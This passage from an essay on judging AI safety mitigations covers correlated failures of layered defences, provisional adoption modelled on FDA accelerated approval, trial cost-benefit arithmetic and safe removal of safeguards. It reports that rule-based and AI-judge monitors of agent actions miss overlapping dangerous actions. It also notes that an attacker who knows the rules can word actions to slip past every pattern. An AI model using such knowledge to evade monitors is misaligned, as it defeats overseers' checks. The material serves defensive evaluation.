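So the two sides disagree less about collecting evidence than about what to do before it arrives. Reporting rules can also become placebos if nobody reads the reports. Casper and colleagues expect the public and the courts to use the reports, a prediction that could be checked.

### When several weak layers give strong protection

A developer may defend a weak filter as one layer among many, but extra layers reduce risk only if they don't all fail in the same situations. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent and an accident happens only when all ten fail, the chance of an accident is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, which is far lower than with a single protection that fails 1% of the time. If all ten fail in the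 same situations, the chance of an accident is still 10%, the same as with one of them alone.

Even a rare shared failure can cancel most of the benefit. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety work at the Large Hadron Collider, describes two barriers that a common cause, such as a power cut, can defeat together. If the common cause has probability *q*c and the barriers otherwise fail independently with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, then

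chance that both fail = *q*c + (1 − *q*c) × *q*₁ × *q*₂

Two barriers that each fail independently once in 100 times would fail together once in 10,000 times. If a common cause also disables both once in 1,000 times, they fail together about once in 900 times, or about eleven times as often. The setting that switched off Anthropic's classifiers for contractors would have been a common cause if it had also switched off a second filter.

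Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether protections for AI agents miss the same dangerous actions. (This paper is separate from Yang and colleagues' tests of web defences.) The protections were 174 written rules that look for dangerous patterns in an agent's proposed action, and several AI models that judge the same action. The rules missed 13.4% of 560 dangerous actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% should have missed 1.1% together if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. Adding the second judge halved the misses, but a buyer who multiplied the separate rates would have expected a cut of about nine-tenths.

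The actions came from fixed collections, and no attacker adapted to the protections. Someone who had read the rules could word a dangerous action to avoid every pattern, so Yang warns against relying on these figures when facing such attackers.

Software engineers met the same problem in a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, which *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts. Programs that different people had written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a repeat of the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, which also tended to fail on the same inputs. It adds that the errors of different AI models tend to become more alike as the models improve, so adding a second AI judge may help less in future.

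Training methods may also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven ways of making AI systems safe against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three methods that are easy to add to current practice shared almost all of their weaknesses. These methods train a model on people's ratings, on another AI's ratings, or on guidance from a weaker supervisor. The comparison is theoretical, and the researchers call it exploratory.

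The layered argument is therefore a good reason to keep a weak measure that stops some attacks the others miss, but not one that stops nothing. A developer who relies on the argument should report how often all the layers fail together.

### Adopting a measure for a fixed period

Provisional adoption gives people the measure now and commits its owner to finding out whether it works. Before launch, the owner writes down four things, shown here for the company with the email filter:

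| Commitment | Example |
|---|---|
| A fixed term | Six months |
| A named outcome | Confidential documents that leave the company without the user's consent |
| A comparison | A holdout of randomly chosen accounts without the filter |
| A result that ends the measure | The data rule out a halving of leaks |

The owner also needs a plan for an unclear result, such as allowing only one extension. This should satisfy much of what both sides want, because people can adopt a measure without waiting years for proof but can't keep a useless one by promising a study they never run.

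A holdout doesn't suit catastrophic harms or attackers who can keep opening new accounts. In these cases the named outcome can come from an attack test instead, such as whether skilled testers who know the defence need at least ten times as long to get dangerous instructions as they do without the defence. Switching off such a safeguard when its term ends could be reckless. The owner can instead leave it on but stop the company from citing it as a reason a model is safe to release.

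### What happened when medicine tried this

The FDA has approved drugs on similar terms since 1992, when people with AIDS were dying while they waited for full trials. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate outcome, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm that benefit.

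Many of those trials were late. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) examined approvals from 2012 to mid-2021. Companies typically had three and a half years to finish. Of the 100 trials completed or due by September 2021, 54 were late. Half of the late trials had since met the requirement, typically a year after the deadline, and another 24 were still unfinished, typically 1.8 years past it. Companies faced few consequences, according to the paper.

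*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted from 1992 to 2021 still had unfinished confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had missed an original completion date, four of them by between five and nearly twelve years. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion in four years on drugs with overdue trials.

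Failed drugs also stayed on sale for a long time. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that, by August 2025, 23 cancer uses that the FDA had approved based on trials without a control group had been withdrawn. These approvals had lasted five years on average, and one had lasted ten.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that about 179,000 older Americans who used new cancer drugs through early access gained about 76,000 years of life between them, at an extra cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion. Three approvals produced 68% of the gain, and 17% of the patients took drugs for uses that were later withdrawn. A rule against early adoption would have been a bad one, because many patients would have died sooner if they had had to wait. But no one could have identified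 the three most beneficial approvals without the later trials.

Congress tightened the rules for accelerated drug approval in 2022. FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval and can withdraw a failed drug faster, and companies must report progress every 180 days (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, 2026). FDA can also set enrolment targets and a completion date for the trial (FDA Law Blog, *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough*, 2025). Starting the trial early matters because patients have less reason to join once they can get the drug without it. The owner of an AI mitigation has the same problem, because withholding a new filter from some users at launch is much easier than taking it away from them a year later.

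Sometimes the process ends as intended. In September 2026 the FDA withdrew its approval of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca for patients whose disease had progressed after chemotherapy, because a trial failed to show that it helped them live longer. It kept the drug's other approval, as a maintenance treatment (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). An AI company could likewise remove a filter from its chatbot and keep it on its agents.

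Delays persist, including in studies that FDA orders after ordinary approvals. In 2021, FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, on condition that its maker run a further safety study. Hilzenrath (2026) reported in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that the study had enrolled 21 of a planned 300 patients by autumn 2025. Meanwhile, FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug.

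Germany has a closer precedent for software. Since 2020 doctors there have been able to prescribe health apps, and an app can join the official list provisionally for 12 months while its maker gathers evidence. *Digital Health Applications (DiGAs) on a Fast Track* (Goeldner and Gehder, 2024) found that 64 apps had joined the list by July 2024. Of these, 24 had moved from provisional to permanent listing, 11 had been permanent from the start, 21 were still provisional and 8 had left the list. Most of the apps that became permanent took well over a year, and a third took two years, the longest the rules allow. Makers of the permanent apps relied on randomized trials, so software companies can run such trials on this timescale. A maker gets only one provisional listing and must wait a year to reapply after a refusal, according to *The Italian landscape of digital therapeutics in a European context*.

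A reviewer should trust a mitigation less when its owner keeps postponing the test, though delays can have innocent causes. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that cancer drugs with larger benefits finished their confirmatory trials sooner.

### Working out whether a trial is worth its cost

Suppose a mitigation has a 40% chance of working. If it works, it prevents 50 units of harm a year, and otherwise it prevents none. It costs 10 units a year to run, where a unit of cost is as bad as a unit of harm. The company expects to use it for ten years.

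Adopting the mitigation for everyone prevents 0.4 × 50 = 20 units a year on average. Subtracting the running cost leaves 10 a year, or 100 over ten years.

The company could instead trial the measure on a random half of its users for a year, at an extra cost of 15, and continue only if the trial finds a benefit. In that year the measure costs 5 to run and prevents 25 units if it works. Each later year is worth 50 − 10 = 40 if the measure works, so nine years are worth 360. If the company continues with a useless measure, those nine years cost it 90.

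| Choice | If the measure works (40%) | If it doesn't (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for ten years | 10 × 40 = 400 | 10 × −10 = −100 | 100 |
| Perfect trial | 25 − 5 − 15 + 360 = 365 | −5 − 15 = −20 | 134 |
| Trial with 80% power and 5% false positives | 25 − 5 − 15 + 0.8 × 360 = 293 | −5 − 15 − 0.05 × 90 = −24.5 | about 103 |

Power is the chance that the trial detects a measure that works. At 80% power, the company will drop one in five measures that work, which takes 29 units off the average. This loss cancels most of what the company gains by avoiding useless measures.

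The realistic trial is therefore only just worth running, and small changes can make immediate adoption the better choice:

| What changes | Realistic trial is the best choice | Perfect trial is the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of the trial | Below 17.5 | Below 49 |
| Chance beforehand that the measure works | Between 8% and 41% | Between 5% and 70% |
| Total years of use | More than 9 | More than 4.3 |
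| Power, with 5% false positives | Above 78% | Not applicable |

Below the lower chances in the second row, the company should neither adopt the measure nor test it.

The third row is a problem for AI companies, which replace their models every few months. A year-long trial isn't worth running if its result applies to only one model, but a trial can be worthwhile if its result carries over to later models or if it is much quicker and cheaper. The calculation in the example comes out the same for a one-month trial of a measure with a ten-month life, provided the trial's cost shrinks in proportion.

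A trial with low power can be worse than no trial. Adopting the measure is worthwhile here if the chance that it works is above 10/50, or 20%. A negative result from the trial with 80% power lowers that chance from 40% to 12%, so the company should drop the measure. Hong and colleagues' biology trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. With that much power, a negative result would lower the chance only to 31%. The company should then adopt the measure whatever the trial finds, so it would have paid for a trial that couldn't change its decision.

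The example also assumes that the measure can't hurt anyone. If the 60% chance of failure is instead a 50% chance that the measure fails harmlessly and a 10% chance that it causes 50 units of harm a year, immediate adoption is worth only 50. The realistic trial is still worth about 100, provided it always catches a harmful measure. This is probably the best argument for testing measures that, like the heart drugs in CAST, seem too sensible to need a trial.

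All these inputs are guesses, so someone who wants a particular answer can choose inputs that produce it. The calculation is more useful for finding which guess the decision depends on. It shouldn't be used for a rare catastrophe that no trial could detect, because any trial's power would be close to zero.

### Who should decide

The people who built a measure should explain how it works and help test it, since they know it best, but somebody else should decide whether to keep it. Inside a company, that could be a named executive whose budget and reputation don't depend on the measure, with outsiders checking the analysis. If the company cites the measure to governments or customers as a reason to trust a model, an outsider should also judge whether the evidence is good enough.

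An independent body can still overrule its own experts. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* examined 24 drugs and found problems with three, all of which FDA had approved despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers. For two of them, FDA considered analyses that weren't in the company's original plan. Two of the three are now off the market. Whoever decides about an AI mitigation should be free to depart from the plan, because circumstances change, but should have to publish the reason.

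Experts also have no special authority to decide how many biologists a safeguard may block in order to stop one attack. The people who bear the harm and the people who lose access should have a say. Legislators could make adoption provisional in laws such as New York's on chatbot reminders by setting an end date and allowing companies to run approved trials of alternatives.

### How to remove a measure safely

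A measure that performs badly by itself may be the only one that stops a particular attack, so removing the measure with the worst score can be a mistake. In Yang's study, a crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions. Yet when Yang added it to each of four trios of AI judges, it caught nine actions that a trio had let through, counting an action once for each trio that missed it. An upgrade to the main rules cut their own miss rate by a fifth, but it caught nothing that both the existing rules and a trio had missed. These counts treat sending an action to a human reviewer as a miss.

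The owner should therefore start by replaying past attacks and counting those that only this measure stops. A count of zero supports withdrawal, but if 560 attacks were replayed, the measure could still be the only protection against about one attack in 190, by the rule of three. Testers who know the measure is being withdrawn should also attack the system without it.

Next, the owner can set the measure to record what it would have blocked, without blocking it, and have people check whether anything harmful got through. For accidental harms, the owner can then run a removal trial like Chrome's and end it if harm reaches a set limit. Such a trial is too risky for catastrophic harms, so the owner has to rely on the attack tests for those.

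The owner should remove one measure at a time, retest, and keep the removed measure ready to switch back on for a few months. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change. The owner should also tell customers who relied on the measure and correct any safety report that credited it. A written record of why the measure was removed, and what would justify bringing it back, makes it less likely that a new manager will reintroduce it after the next incident.

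### A table for the reviewer

| Question | Acceptable evidence | Sign of a placebo | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it supposed to do? | A claim naming the harm, attacker, size of effect, period and comparison | "Improves safety" or "best practice" | Return it until a result could refute it |
| Is it running? | A harmless test item blocked on every route and for every kind of input | Only a policy or a settings page | Fix it before measuring anything |
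| Does it add anything? | The same attacks with and without it, and nothing else changed | A count of blocks that includes requests the model would have refused | Remove it in a test and compare |
| Does it resist attackers who adapt? | Attacks by people who know the defence, with effort and success rates reported | A perfect score on a published list | Pay for an adaptive test, or limit the claim to crude attacks |
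| How much does a clean result prove? | The number of independent trials, the highest failure rate still possible and the grader's miss rate | "No failures found" | Calculate the limit and compare it with expected use |
| Does it reduce harm in use? | A randomized trial large enough to detect the claimed effect | A better surrogate score, or a fall in incidents with no control group | Adopt provisionally if a trial is worth its cost |
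| Whom could it hurt? | Harms counted in both groups, including people at high risk | A report that covers only benefits | Add harm measures, and stop if harm exceeds the agreed limit |
| Does it fail when other layers fail? | The rate at which all layers fail together | Separate failure rates multiplied together | Give no credit for overlap |
| Who can end it, and when? | A date, a result that would end it and a decision-maker with no stake in it | An overdue study, or no end date | Stop giving it credit, then renew it on new evidence or remove it safely |
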